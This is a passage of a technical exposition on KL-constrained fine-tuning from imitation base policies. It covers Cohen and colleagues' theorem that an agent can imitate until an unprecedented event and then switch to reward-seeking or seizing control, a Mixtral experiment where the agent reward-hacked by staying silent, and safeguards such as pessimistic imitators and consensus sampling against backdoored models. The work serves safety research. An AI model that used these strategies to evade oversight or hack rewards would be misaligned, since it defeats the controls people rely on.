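So far, h has been a single distribution that the imitator fails to match. In practice, designers also have to decide what h is.

#### Many demonstrators

Demonstrations usually come from many people, so h is a mixture of their policies. Even if the base model imitates h perfectly, a policy close to h may not behave like a typical person. Suppose each recorded episode comes from one of 1,000 employees, chosen at random. An episode's probability under h is then at least 1/1,000 of its probability under any one employee's policy. A policy that behaves exactly like the worst employee therefore has a KL divergence from h of at most ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats, however long the episode is.

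An imitator can also combine different people's behaviour in ways that match none of them. Suppose half the staff refund at once and never add a voucher, while the other half investigate first and finish with a voucher. An imitator that ignores its earlier actions would give both a refund and a voucher in a quarter of cases. Rohatgi and colleagues list this as one reason why every candidate model may fail to match people exactly, since the models see only the current state while the demonstrators' choices depend on the whole history.

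When actions are continuous, the imitator may average incompatible strategies. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of machine learning for robots, distinguishes this error from a poor fit to the recorded actions and from drifting into states that no demonstration covers. Suppose half the drivers pass an obstacle by steering to −1 and half by steering to +1, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. The best-fitting normal distribution has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of about 1, so its most likely action is to drive straight into the obstacle. At zero, ln(b/h) is about 48 nats. A more flexible model can avoid this error by representing both strategies.

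The behaviour that the bounds allow also depends on which data the designers choose, and the mathematics does not determine that choice. Das and Srivastava note that each source of text, or each fixed combination of sources, defines its own distribution, so a statement that is normal in one may never occur in another. If the designers of the complaints assistant include records from a department that does delete accounts, deletion becomes part of h, and a policy that deletes accounts may be within every bound.

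#### Situations without precedent

In a situation that nobody has faced, h can only mean what the demonstrators would do if they faced it. That question may still have a definite answer, for example when it asks how the staff would handle a complaint about a new product. It is less clear what they would do if they could read every customer's file at once, as a computer system might.

Some new situations result from the system's own actions. The bound on b(A) covers these situations if designers limit the probability of whole episodes and the environment responds as it did when the demonstrations were recorded. This is because an episode in which the system creates a state that people never create is itself an episode that people never produce. The bound does not cover outside changes, such as a new law or a new kind of customer. Chen and colleagues assume that the prompts have the same distribution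 before and after fine-tuning, and note that relaxing this assumption requires an extra term for the mismatch.

Designers can collect some of the missing data by letting the imitator act and asking people what they would have done in the situations it reaches. Foster and colleagues prove that this interactive approach cannot improve on behaviour cloning in the worst case, if the candidate policies include the human one and use the same parameters at every step. They expect the approach to help in practice, where those assumptions often fail. People must still judge the new situations before the system acts in them unsupervised.

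Without such answers, the imitator has to extrapolate. In a state it has never seen, the add-one imitator gives each of ten actions a probability of 10%, so a policy can take any one of them with certainty and have a KL divergence of only 2.3 nats from the imitator in that state. A more sophisticated imitator would use similarities to familiar situations, but Cohen and colleagues argue that even an ideal one must give meaningful probability to many actions the demonstrators would never take, because it lacks the evidence to rule them out.

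## Simple behaviours that a Bayesian imitator cannot rule out

An ideal imitator would consider every possible explanation of the demonstrators' behaviour and weigh each one by the evidence. Cohen and colleagues prove that even with such an imitator, an optimised policy can switch to near-maximal reward-seeking once something unprecedented happens. The switch adds only a limited, one-off amount to the policy's KL divergence from the imitator. That amount does not depend on how safely the demonstrators behaved, and more demonstrations barely raise it. The 2024 preprint and the version published in 2025 at a conference on uncertainty in AI have the same central claims.

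### Predicting people with a mixture of hypotheses

A Bayesian imitator starts with a list of hypotheses about the demonstrators. Each hypothesis ν assigns a probability to every possible next action and has a prior weight w(ν). After the imitator observes a record x, the weight of ν becomes proportional to w(ν)ν(x), so hypotheses that predicted the record well gain weight. The imitator's prediction is the weighted average of the hypotheses' predictions, called the Bayes mixture and written ξ. In this section, ξ is the base policy.

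A Bayesian mixture ξ gives any sequence at least w(ν) times the probability that hypothesis ν gives it, where w(ν) is the prior weight of ν. If the human distribution h is one of the hypotheses, KL(h‖ξ) is therefore at most ln(1/w(h)) over the whole record, however long. With a prior weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, that is 693 nats, or less than 0.001 nats per action over a million actions. This is why Bayesian mixtures are excellent predictors. But the same inequality prevents the mixture from ruling out any false hypothesis that the record has not yet contradicted.

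Suppose the complaints assistant's imitator considers only two hypotheses. The first is that the staff never delete accounts. The second is that they delete none until the first complaint about a new product, and delete every account from then on. If the second takes 20 more bits to describe and each bit halves the prior weight, it starts with about a millionth of the first's weight. Records from before the product launch cannot change that ratio, because both hypotheses predict them equally well.

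When the new product arrives, the imitator therefore gives deletion a probability of about one in a million. A policy that deletes the account has a KL divergence from the imitator of 20 ln 2, or 13.9 nats. The deletion is evidence about the staff, and updating on it raises the imitator's probability for the second hypothesis to 1. Further deletions then add nothing to the divergence, so the total for a thousand deletions is still 13.9 nats. If the imitator instead treated each complaint as independent, with a fixed deletion rate of one in a million, the total would be 13,800 nats.

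*Solomonoff induction*, which Ray Solomonoff developed in the 1960s, is a Bayesian mixture that includes every hypothesis a computer program can express. A program of ℓ bits has a prior weight of 2⁻ℓ, so shorter programs get more weight. Equivalently, ξ(x) is the probability that a computer running a program of random bits outputs a string that begins with x.

The Kolmogorov complexity, K, of an output or behaviour is the length of the shortest program that produces it. A million repetitions of the word "refund" have low complexity because a short loop prints them, while a record of a million coin tosses almost certainly needs a program of about a million bits. K depends on the programming language, but for any two languages the difference is at most a fixed number of bits. Cohen and colleagues use Solomonoff induction as a model of extremely careful and open-minded reasoning. No computer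 can run it exactly, but a program can approximate it more closely given more time.

### The theorem and its proof

The theorem treats the agent's lifetime as a single history of actions and observations. Trusted people choose the early actions, and the agent chooses the later ones. A utility function U gives each complete history of m steps a score between 0 and 1, such as its total reward rescaled to that range. An event E is a condition on the history, such as the arrival of a complaint in a new language. It is unprecedented if it has never happened before, in the demonstrations or to the agent.

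Suppose E happens for the first time after a history x, and let V* be the highest expected utility available from then on, according to the mixture's own predictions of what the agent will observe. Then for any v below V*, there is a policy π with an expected utility above v and

KL(π‖ξ) ≤ Δ ln 2 nats, where Δ = K(U) + K(E) + K(vξ(x)) + d.

The constant d is the length of some connecting code, which Cohen and colleagues describe as enough to implement a search tree, Bayes' rule and a few "if" statements. The divergence covers every action from E to the end of the m steps, whatever the agent observes.

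To prove this, we can take any hypothesis ν in the mixture and write a second program that does exactly what ν does until E happens, then searches for a policy with an expected utility above v and follows it. Besides the code for ν, the second program needs only descriptions of U and E, a target at which to stop searching and the connecting code. It is therefore at most Δ bits longer than the program for ν, so its prior weight is at least 2^−Δ times that of ν.

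Until E happens, the two programs give the same probability to everything in the record, so the evidence cannot favour either of them, and the ratio of their weights is still at least 2^−Δ when E occurs. Every hypothesis has a switching counterpart of this kind. Since the weights of the original hypotheses add up to one, the counterparts together hold at least 2^−Δ of the total weight. They all now predict the same policy, π, so for every sequence of actions a from that point on,

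ξ(a) ≥ 2^−Δ π(a).

The natural logarithm of π(a)/ξ(a) is therefore at most Δ ln 2 for every sequence, and so is its average, the KL divergence. This bound equals Δ bits, or about 0.69Δ nats. The preprint gives Δ/log 2 instead, which is equivalent if the logarithm is base 2. If the logarithm is natural, the preprint's bound is about 1.44Δ nats, which is valid but about twice as large as necessary.

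The stopping target, vξ(x), is the least intuitive part of Δ. The program can approximate expected utilities only from below and before dividing by the history's probability, ξ(x), so its target has to be the product vξ(x). Cohen and colleagues note that v can be chosen to make this product simple. A rough estimate suggests that the term is small. For a history with a probability of 2^−1,000,000, about 36 bits plus a constant are enough to specify a target within 1% of the optimum.

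The proof limits the density ratio of every sequence, so the result also applies to quantilizers. A quantilizer over whole episodes can adopt the switching policy if q is at or below 2^−Δ. With q = 0.01, this is possible only if Δ is at most 6.6 bits.

### Why reward-seeking counts as simple

In algorithmic information theory, a behaviour is simple if a short program produces it, however long the program takes to run. A plan to take control of a company's computers might fill many pages, but the instruction "search for the actions with the highest total reward" is short. The mixture therefore gives more weight to the hypothesis that people will start maximising reward than to most equally strange hypotheses about what they will do next.

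Cohen and colleagues are concerned with agents that could obtain the maximum reward permanently by seizing control of the mechanism that delivers it. They assume that only such unsafe strategies come close to the maximum and that the agent is clever enough to find them. Under these assumptions, a safe KL budget must be too small to allow the switching policy. The theorem therefore sets an upper limit of Δ ln 2 on the budget, but a budget below that limit is not necessarily safe.

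The agent can imitate the base policy until an unprecedented event occurs, then use its whole KL budget to deviate. KL divergences add up over time and imitation adds none, so the full budget is still available after the wait. This strategy would fail only if the reward depended on acting quickly.

The low KL divergence also depends on the imitator updating on the agent's own actions. In the theorem, as in the two-hypothesis example, the mixture uses them as further evidence about the demonstrators. After a few reward-seeking actions, it assigns a higher probability to more of them, so later steps add little divergence. If the weights were fixed from the moment of the switch, every step could add as much as Δ ln 2. A language model makes this update automatically, because it predicts each token from all the preceding text, including text that the optimised policy wrote.

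### Why more demonstrations barely help

The bound does not explicitly depend on the number of demonstrations. A longer record can help only by including more of the simple events, so that the simplest event still unprecedented takes more bits to describe. Cohen and colleagues compare the simplest new event in an adult's past month with the simplest new event in a baby's second month of life, and the adult's is only slightly more complicated.

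They prove in Proposition 2 that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur at time t grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The proof uses the event that the history reaches length T, which always happens eventually. Describing this event takes about K(T) bits, and some large numbers have very short descriptions.

The growth is slow. After a billion steps, the agent can wait for step 10¹⁰. With a record a billion times longer, the agent could wait for step 10¹⁹. Writing 19 instead of 10 as the exponent takes only one or two more bits, so the longer record raises this part of the switching cost by about one nat.

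The proposition allows the simple event to lie very far in the future, and in this example the agent could wait up to nine times the length of the record for it. Reaching the ten-billionth step would also be an odd reason for people to change their behaviour. Cohen and colleagues give the more practical case of self-driving cars, whose developers keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite having enormous datasets.

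Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, measure novelty more precisely. They define the stopping complexity of a moment as the length of the shortest program that reads the history step by step and halts at that moment. Its stopping probability is the chance that a random program halts there. These probabilities add up to less than one over any history, so fewer than 22,026 moments can have a stopping probability of at least 1/22,026, which corresponds to 10 nats. Most moments in a long history are therefore not novel enough to allow a switch in behaviour that uses few nats, but an optimiser needs only one that is.

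### A teacher that learned to say nothing

To test whether something similar happens in practice, Cohen and colleagues fine-tuned Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model trained only to predict text. The agent wrote a teacher's side of a conversation, and Mixtral wrote the student's replies. After each reply, a small sentiment classifier gave the agent a reward between 0 and 1 according to how positive the student sounded. Each episode ended when the transcript reached 256 tokens.

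Positive replies are a plausible sign of good teaching in ordinary conversations, but nobody would want a teacher to maximise them regardless of the consequences. Mixtral was also the base policy. Its training lowers KL(h‖b), the divergence that a Bayesian imitator keeps small, although Mixtral is not an explicit Bayesian mixture.

The researchers first tried the usual constant KL penalty per token but could not find a suitable weight. Either the reward from some strategy outweighed the penalty, or the penalty was so strong that the agent never learned anything. So they built a network that enforces a KL budget for the whole episode, with one output that sets how much of the remaining budget to use on the next token. Training lasted 6 million steps, and the budget rose from zero to its final value over the first 3 million.

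They trained three agents with a budget of 20 nats and four with a budget of 10. They discarded one of the 10-nat agents because it earned much less reward than the others, so the results describe three successful runs at each budget. Discarding it suits a study of what a well-optimised agent does, but the results do not show how often training produces such an agent.

#### Paying once for silence

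With 20 nats, the agent learned to leave the teacher's turns empty. The student then gave empty replies too, which the classifier scored as neutral, with a reward of 0.5. This increased the total reward because empty turns are short. If an ordinary exchange took 50 tokens and an empty one took 10, an episode would fit about five ordinary exchanges, earning at most 5, or about 25 empty ones, earning 12.5. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing, which made room for more exchanges.

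The agent used a large share of its KL budget on the first few replies. Once the transcript contained several empty turns, Mixtral also predicted more of them, so staying silent added very little KL divergence. With a budget of 10 nats, the agent could not make the change in spacing or guarantee empty replies, but it used nearly all of the budget to move towards silence and partly succeeded.

The researchers then retrained the agents on episodes of 512 tokens with the same total budgets, which halved the average divergence per token from the base policy. Despite this, empty replies were about as frequent as before with 10 nats and more frequent with 20. In the longer episodes, a larger share of the transcript came after the switch.

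A budget of 10 nats over 256 tokens and one of 20 nats over 512 both average 0.039 nats per token, yet the agent with the larger total could establish silence much more reliably. For this reason, Cohen and colleagues advise developers to think about total divergence. A commenter in the forum discussion *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base* similarly suggests, from general experience, that the penalty keeps individual sentences natural but hardly constrains a model's long-term plans, so a model can reason towards blatant reward hacking in well-written paragraphs.

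GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, compared pairs of transcripts. For each pair of policies, the table shows which one the model favoured and how often it did so.

| Policies compared | Better teacher behaviour | More complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Base and 10-nat | Base, 84.7% | Base, 71.0% |
| Base and 20-nat | Base, 88.7% | Base, 96.0% |
| 10-nat and 20-nat | 10-nat, 82.3% | 10-nat, 85.7% |

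The 95% margins of error are between 2 and 5 percentage points, so the preference for the base policy is clear for these agents. But there were only three training runs at each budget, so results for other agents might differ by more than these margins. The verdicts also come from one automated judge, though it is unsurprising that a silent teacher would lose.

#### Did the drift from people exceed the budget?

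The budget limited the agents' divergence from Mixtral, but Cohen and colleagues argue that the agents diverged more from the people whose text Mixtral imitates. If a policy always does something that people do in one conversation in 22,000, its divergence from people is at least 10 nats, because e¹⁰ is about 22,000. Cohen and colleagues think it implausible that a teacher repeatedly says nothing to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you" in even one in 22,000 of the conversations collected for training.

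The figure of 22,000 applies to a policy that is always silent in this way, which the 10-nat agent was not. If it were silent in this way in half of its conversations, the human rate would have to be below about one in two billion to guarantee a divergence above 10 nats. For a 20-nat agent that is always silent, the corresponding rate is one in 485 million.

Nobody has measured how often such conversations occur in Mixtral's training data. Web text includes blank forms, broken transcripts and scripts with missing lines, any of which might teach a model that empty turns follow one another. The argument is plausible for real teachers, who would hardly ever behave like this, but weaker for the mix of documents Mixtral was trained to predict.

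#### What the experiment left untested

Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment does not test one step of their argument, the claim that policies that nearly maximise reward are simple. Silence is probably close to optimal for this reward, but it is simple because a short description such as "say nothing" produces it without any search for reward, not because it is optimal. The experiment therefore shows an optimiser steering a language model into a simple, unhelpful pattern. It does not show whether an optimiser could as easily steer the model into a complicated plan whose only short description is "maximise reward".

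### How much the theorem matters for real systems

#### The size of the switching cost

Budgets of 10 and 20 nats equal about 14 and 29 bits. Even 29 bits is less than four characters of ordinary computer text, which is hardly enough for a program that implements search and Bayes' rule. A realistic Δ might be thousands of bits, although a programming language with suitable built-in commands would make it smaller.

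A KL budget below Δ ln 2 can still allow the agent to switch policies some of the time. Suppose that, when the unprecedented event occurs, the agent follows π with probability s and the base policy otherwise. Because KL divergence is convex, the divergence from the base policy is at most s times what it would be if the agent always switched. The table gives a lower bound on the highest switching probability that a 20-nat budget allows.

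| Δ | Full switching cost | Chance of switching with 20 nats |
|---|---|---|
| 29 bits | 20 nats | about 100% |
| 100 bits | 69 nats | 29% |
| 1,000 bits | 693 nats | 2.9% |
| 10,000 bits | 6,931 nats | 0.3% |

A 0.3% chance that an agent permanently escapes human control is not tolerable, even if the same chance of a strange answer may be. If the harm is severe enough, a large Δ is much less reassuring than the gap between 20 and 6,931 nats suggests.

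A KL limit of 10 nats per answer allows 10,000 nats over a thousand answers, which is more than even a 10,000-bit switch requires. A separate limit on each answer might still prevent the switch if most of the divergence had to occur in one answer. The theorem does not show whether the agent could spread the divergence over many answers.

A KL penalty gives less protection the longer the agent runs. With a penalty weight of β, switching to reward-seeking incurs a one-time penalty of at most βΔ ln 2, while the extra reward keeps accumulating. Suppose Δ is 1,000 bits, β is 0.2 and reward-seeking earns an extra 0.1 per step. The penalty is then at most 139, and the extra reward exceeds it within about 1,400 steps, or about 2,800 if β is doubled.

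#### Whether neural networks resemble the ideal imitator

Cohen and colleagues say the main limitation of their negative result is that it relies on Solomonoff induction, an unrealistic algorithm. But they argue that if an ideally careful reasoner fails, we should be wary of systems that come to reason more carefully. They also cite Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who has argued that neural networks generalise well because they approximate a preference for short programs.

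Recent papers disagree about that resemblance. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that the ordinary practice of keeping a network's weights small already favours algorithmic simplicity very strongly. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) discusses an experiment in which networks with random weights tended to compute functions with short descriptions, as measured by a standard compression method. It objects that any predictor can be seen as preferring simplicity under some measure of description length, so this result does not justify treating the network's preference as a stand-in for Solomonoff's. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) adds that recent explanations of why networks generalise define simplicity for individual models but do not prove that simpler models generalise better.

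The argument about drift requires only that the base policy give some unwanted behaviour enough probability for an optimiser to adopt it despite the KL penalty. It does not require a full resemblance. Developers can calculate this probability directly from the model for a specific behaviour such as silence, without deciding what kind of simplicity the network prefers, but they cannot do so for plans that nobody has thought of.

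Computing time is a more serious difference. Solomonoff induction includes programs that search through every possible plan, and it does not reduce their prior weight for running a long time. A neural network does a limited amount of computation per token, so it cannot predict the outcome of a search that it could not carry out. It may still give meaningful probability to easily computed patterns, such as saying nothing, and perhaps to plans that a person could devise. This difference matters less as imitators become better at planning, since they can then predict the actions of a more capable reward-seeker.

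Ordinary imitators can also rule out more behaviours than the theorem assumes. *Posterior Behavioral Cloning* (Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues, 2025) studies imitators that copy the frequencies in the demonstrations. If such an imitator has seen a state three times, it gives zero probability to every action that the demonstrators did not take on those three occasions, so any finite KL budget rules those actions out, however simple they are. These can include actions that the demonstrators take at other times, in which case fine-tuning may never match the demonstrators' performance.

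Wagenmaker and colleagues therefore train a base policy to spread its probability more widely where data are scarce, reflecting its uncertainty about the demonstrator. With a uniform prior and a finite set of actions, averaging over this uncertainty gives the same formula as the add-one imitator described earlier. In simulated and real robot tasks, the new base policies performed no worse before reinforcement learning and improved more during it. Developers who want efficient fine-tuning thus have a practical reason to build imitators that keep many behaviours possible, despite the risk shown by the theorem.

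#### Whether training would find the switching policy

The theorem proves that a policy exists, but training may not find it. An exact optimiser with a sufficient budget would do at least as well as the switching policy by its own estimate of reward, and if only unsafe strategies score so highly, it would be unsafe. A real training run improves the policy gradually from experience. It can learn a pattern such as silence because partial silence already earns more reward, but a plan that is rewarded only when complete provides no intermediate reward to learn from. An agent that plans ahead with a model of the world would not need intermediate rewards.

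The switching policy's high reward is also only an expectation under the mixture's predictions. An unprecedented event makes those predictions uncertain, because the mixture contains hypotheses under which the world starts behaving differently at that moment. Ebtekar and Cohen use this uncertainty to make an agent cautious. If the agent considers very large losses possible, it cannot rule out that a simple, unprecedented event will cause them, so its expected reward falls just when a switch would otherwise incur the smallest KL penalty. Their design then hands control to a trusted mentor. In Theorem 1, by contrast, the worst possible utility is 0, so the same uncertainty does little to deter a switch.

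One reader of the forum post by Cohen and colleagues argued that if an agent can extrapolate past rewards to a new situation, it can probably extrapolate normal behaviour too, so imitation should be no weaker a guide than reward. Another replied that rewards often extend further, because people can recognise a won game of chess or a cure for malaria even when they would never have taken the steps towards it. This asymmetry is real, and it applies equally to benefits and harms, since an agent can use unfamiliar means to achieve what its designers want or to exploit a faulty reward.

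A further comment compared the silent teacher to adversarial images, in which tiny pixel changes fool a classifier. It proposed applying the KL penalty at several scales, so that a conversation would have to look normal both token by token and in summary. Developers would need a separate model of what summaries of human conversations look like. Reusing the base model would not be enough, because summarising an outcome cannot increase the divergence between two policies. A separate model might give "the teacher never spoke" a far lower probability than Mixtral gives to the corresponding string of empty turns, which would raise the penalty.

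## Base policies that abstain or ask when uncertain

An optimiser can exploit an imitator only where the imitator overestimates how often people take an action. In the earlier decomposition, KL(π‖h) = KL(π‖b) + E_π[ln(b/h)], the second term cannot be positive if the imitator's probability b(a) is at most the human probability h(a) for every action. An imitator can meet this condition without knowing h exactly by choosing low estimates whenever it is unsure. Its probabilities then sum to less than one, and it can use the remainder to ask a person what to do.

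### The pessimistic Bayesian imitator

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, designed an imitator of this kind. Cohen and colleagues later proposed it as a base policy, because an ordinary Bayesian imitator cannot rule out simple behaviours that people never show. Like the Bayes mixture, it weighs a list of hypotheses about the demonstrator by the evidence. It then chooses an action in three steps:

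1. Rank the hypotheses by posterior weight, and keep each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and those above it. These form the top set.
2. Give each action the lowest probability that any hypothesis in the top set gives it.
3. With the probability left over, ask the demonstrator to choose.

The table applies this to three hypotheses about how the staff handle a certain complaint.

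| | Posterior weight | Investigate | Refund | Delete account | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis A | 0.600 | 88% | 12% | 0 | – |
| Hypothesis B | 0.396 | 70% | 30% | 0 | – |
| Hypothesis C | 0.004 | 50% | 10% | 40% | – |
| Bayes mixture | – | 80.7% | 19.1% | 0.16% | – |
| Pessimistic, α = 0.01 | – | 70% | 12% | 0 | 18% |
| Pessimistic, α = 0.001 | – | 50% | 10% | 0 | 40% |

At α = 0.01, hypothesis C drops out because it has less than 1% of the total weight. At α = 0.001 it stays in, and the imitator asks more often. An optimiser with a KL budget of 4.6 nats from the Bayes mixture could delete 79% of accounts, but with the pessimistic imitator as its base policy it cannot delete any, however large the budget.

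### Why the bound now applies to people

Write ν_α for the pessimistic imitator. If h is in the top set, the proof takes two lines:

- ν_α(a) ≤ h(a) for every action, because ν_α(a) is the minimum over a set that includes h.
- So ln[π(a)/ν_α(a)] ≥ ln[π(a)/h(a)], and averaging over π's actions gives KL(π‖ν_α) ≥ KL(π‖h).

Any policy within a given KL budget of the imitator is therefore within the same budget of the demonstrators. A ratio cap also carries over, since π(a) ≤ ν_α(a)/q ≤ h(a)/q. Both results extend to whole episodes because the first line holds at every step.

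The proof requires the true demonstrator, h, to be among the hypotheses and to stay in the top set. If α is at most δ times h's prior weight, w(h), then h stays there forever with probability at least 1 − δ. It drops out only if its posterior weight falls below α, which requires the mixture to assign the record more than w(h)/α times the probability that h assigns it. When the data come from h, that ratio starts at 1 and does not rise on average. By Ville's inequality, the probability that it ever reaches w(h)/α is therefore at most α/w(h), which is at most δ.

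A list of computer models is unlikely to contain an exact copy of a member of staff, and Cohen, Hutter and Nanda call the assumption that it does infeasible in many settings. The two-line proof needs a somewhat weaker assumption, that for each action at least one hypothesis in the top set does not overestimate its probability. This can be a different hypothesis for different actions.

The imitator also handles the earlier example in which the staff might start deleting every account when a new product arrives. The deletion hypothesis had about a millionth of its rival's weight, so α = 10⁻⁷ keeps it in the top set. When the first complaint about the product comes in, the two hypotheses have no action in common, so the imitator is certain to ask, and one answer eliminates the false hypothesis.

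### How often it has to ask

Let θ be the probability of asking at a given step. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the expected sum of θ³ over an endless run is at most

N α⁻³ [24/w(h) + 12],

where N is the number of possible actions. A finite sum means that θ cannot stay above any fixed level forever, but the total number of questions can still be infinite. If θ were t^−0.4 at step t, for example, the imitator would ask about 6,600 questions in its first million steps and 420,000 in its first billion. The average rate would fall from 0.7% to 0.04%.

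The bound is far too loose to plan with. In a toy example, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda simulated an imitator that learns to recommend restaurants to three fussy clients, using 531,441 hypotheses and α = 10⁻¹⁴. Each of the 20 runs had 32,768 steps, about 12,300 of which called for a recommendation. The imitator asked 487 times per run on average, and no client quit. The theorem's limit for this example is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, but the sum it bounds could not exceed 32,768 even if the imitator asked at every step.

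The asking probability θ also limits how far the imitator and its human helper can together drift from human behaviour. At any step they take action a with probability ν_α(a) + θh(a), which is at most (1 + θ)h(a). Their total KL divergence from human behaviour is therefore at most the expected sum of θ, which the theorem implies grows no faster than t^(2/3). This bound assumes that the world responds the same way whoever chose the action, so it fails if customers behave differently once they learn that a machine is answering.

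Events that people never cause keep a probability of zero, but the guarantee is weak for events that people cause rarely. With four actions, w(h) = 1% and α = 0.0001, the published upper limit on the probability of a bad event within 1,000 steps drops below 100% only if the probability that people cause it is below about e^(−21,000,000).

#### Could a better algorithm ask less?

Paul Christiano describes a case in which an imitator must ask many questions, in the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (2021), the forum post that announced the algorithm. One of N equally likely hypotheses about a person is true. On most decisions, a single false hypothesis disagrees with the rest, but on one decision the true hypothesis is the one that disagrees, and all the others predict a catastrophic action. The imitator cannot recognise that decision in advance, so it has to ask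 roughly N questions. With a million hypotheses, that is about a million questions, whereas the corresponding error bound for an ordinary Bayesian mixture is ln N, or 13.8 nats.

Michael Cohen replied that such a case is unrealistic, because ordinary data would quickly eliminate most false hypotheses. The ones that matter predict people perfectly until a moment when a wrong prediction would do great harm. Vanessa Kosoy sketched an algorithm for two actions and deterministic hypotheses that asks only when these harmful hypotheses could change which action it chooses. If their total prior weight is at most ε and the true hypothesis has a weight of at least δ, it asks roughly log₂(1/ε) + ε/δ questions. With ε = 1% and δ = 0.01%, that is about 107. Christiano accepted the argument but thought that ε/δ might be 2¹⁰⁰ or more, which would make the method useless. Cohen expected the true hypothesis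 to be simpler, since a harmful one must also compute what a person would do. Nobody has measured this ratio, so the number of questions needed in practice is unknown.

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) proves that, in general, an algorithm must either ask a mentor for help constantly or almost certainly cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that is learnable by ordinary standards, the rate of asking can approach zero while the agent becomes nearly as good as the mentor at avoiding catastrophe. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2026) extends this result to agents that also seek reward in a world where some mistakes are permanent. The agent in this paper asks less often by applying what it learns in one state to similar states, so its safety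 depends on judging similarity correctly.

### When the imitator permits nothing

If the hypotheses in the top set have no action in common, ν_α gives every action a probability of zero, and every policy that acts has an infinite KL divergence from it. When the hypotheses disagree less, a policy that never asks still has a divergence of at least ln[1/(1 − θ)] at each step, which is 0.2 nats for θ = 18% in the example. If θ were 1% on each of 500 decisions, never asking would use at least 5 nats of the KL budget before the policy had improved on anything.

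Cohen and colleagues therefore let the optimised policy decline to act. They suggest asking a person whenever one is available, and giving zero reward to any episode interrupted by declining, so that the optimiser acts whenever its budget allows. Declining is safe for a complaints assistant, which can leave a message in a queue, but not for a car on a motorway. In *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Christiano also raises the possibility that many such systems would meet the same unfamiliar event and all stop at once.

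The imitator is also hard to run, because even a version restricted to fast programs would have to compare an enormous number of them. Cohen and colleagues call a practical approximation an open question and say that nobody has trained a state-of-the-art language model in this way. Researchers have instead built systems that compare a handful of complete models.

### Consensus sampling

Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, combine k models, of which at least s are safe, without knowing which ones. The algorithm runs for up to R rounds. In each round it:

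1. picks one of the k models at random and draws an output y from it
2. computes the probability that every model gives to y
3. returns y with probability equal to the average of the s smallest of these, divided by the average of all k.

The algorithm abstains if it rejects every output it draws. In each round, the chance of drawing y is the average of the k models' probabilities for y. This average cancels the denominator in step 3, so the round returns y with probability equal to the average of the s smallest of those probabilities. Summed over any set of harmful outputs, this is at most the average risk of the s safest models. Over R rounds, the risk is at most R times that average, however the other models behave.

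If a single round returns something with probability Z, the algorithm abstains after R rounds with probability (1 − Z)^R. If hypotheses A, B and C are the three models and s = 2, a single round investigates in 60% of cases, refunds in 11%, returns nothing in 29% and never deletes. Three rounds reduce abstention to 2.4%. With s = 1 and a single round, the algorithm gives the same probabilities as the pessimistic imitator whose top set contains all three models.

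More rounds reduce abstention but loosen the limit on risk, and Kalai, Kalai and Zamir prove that no other method improves on this trade-off in the worst case. The trade-off is favourable only if the safe models often give similar probabilities to the same outputs. If two safe models out of three have an overlap of 0.2 (the sum of the smaller of their two probabilities for each output), 44 rounds are enough to keep abstention below 1%. If the overlap is one in a million, guaranteeing an answer even half the time takes about 1.4 million rounds, and the permitted risk rises by the same factor. Separately trained language models can have very little overlap on long texts, because small differences in style accumulate, so the method is better suited to short or tightly specified answers.

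In a small test of consensus sampling, one of three image sources hid a fictitious credit card number in its pictures. The method returned none of those pictures across 30 prompts, and abstention fell from 37% with one round to zero with four. The test favoured the method because the two ordinary sources were the same model and so overlapped perfectly. The formula predicts abstention of about 50% for one round and 6% for four, and the observed rates are consistent with that given so few prompts.

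#### Shared errors

Consensus sampling removes the part of E_π[ln(b/h)] that comes from errors only a minority of models make, but not the part that comes from errors all the models share. For example, three add-one imitators trained on the same records all give an untried action the same surplus probability, and so does their consensus. The consensus also has to be formed before optimisation and serve as the base policy, with a cap or budget measured from it. If designers first optimise all three models for the same faulty reward, the models may all learn to delete accounts, and consensus sampling won't prevent it.

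Kalai, Kalai and Zamir expect consensus sampling to work better against a backdoor planted in one model than against jailbreaks, since the same jailbreak prompt often works on many models. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) tested groups of language models that discuss medical questions over several rounds, using three underlying models and three sets of questions. It reports that final agreement was no better than chance at indicating a correct answer, and that the way the agreement formed was more informative. Those models could influence one another, unlike the models in consensus sampling, but independent models can also agree because they share a mistake.

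#### Reliable Consensus Sampling

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (Cui, Fu and colleagues, 2026) modifies the algorithm so that it always answers. The modified version, Reliable Consensus Sampling, stores rejected outputs and, after R failures, shortlists those with the highest acceptance probabilities. It then returns the shortlisted output with the largest total probability, summed over all models except the s that assign it the lowest probabilities. The method first appeared in December 2025, and the authors have released code.

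Always answering adds a term to the risk bound, which becomes

R × (average risk of the safe models) + (1 − Z)^R × ρ,

where ρ is the chance that the final step returns something harmful. Cui and colleagues treat the second term as negligible for large R. That requires R to be much larger than 1/Z, which is impractical when the models barely overlap.

The experiments compared the methods using simulated unsafe models. The "safe rate" is the percentage of runs that return an output from a safe model, so abstentions count as failures. The table lists abstentions separately.

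| Setting | Method | From a safe model | From an unsafe model | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe minority | Consensus sampling | 20% | 8% | 72% |
| Unsafe minority | Reliable version | 83% | 17% | 0% |
| Unsafe models collude | Consensus sampling | 1% | 16% | 83% |
| Unsafe models collude | Reliable version | 68% | 32% | 0% |

The reliable version's answers are more likely than the original's to come from a safe model. But it returns about twice as many outputs from unsafe models, because it answers when the original would have abstained. If an unsafe output does much more harm than a missing one, the original is better, especially if a person can handle the cases it declines.

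### Ensembles in place of the hypothesis set

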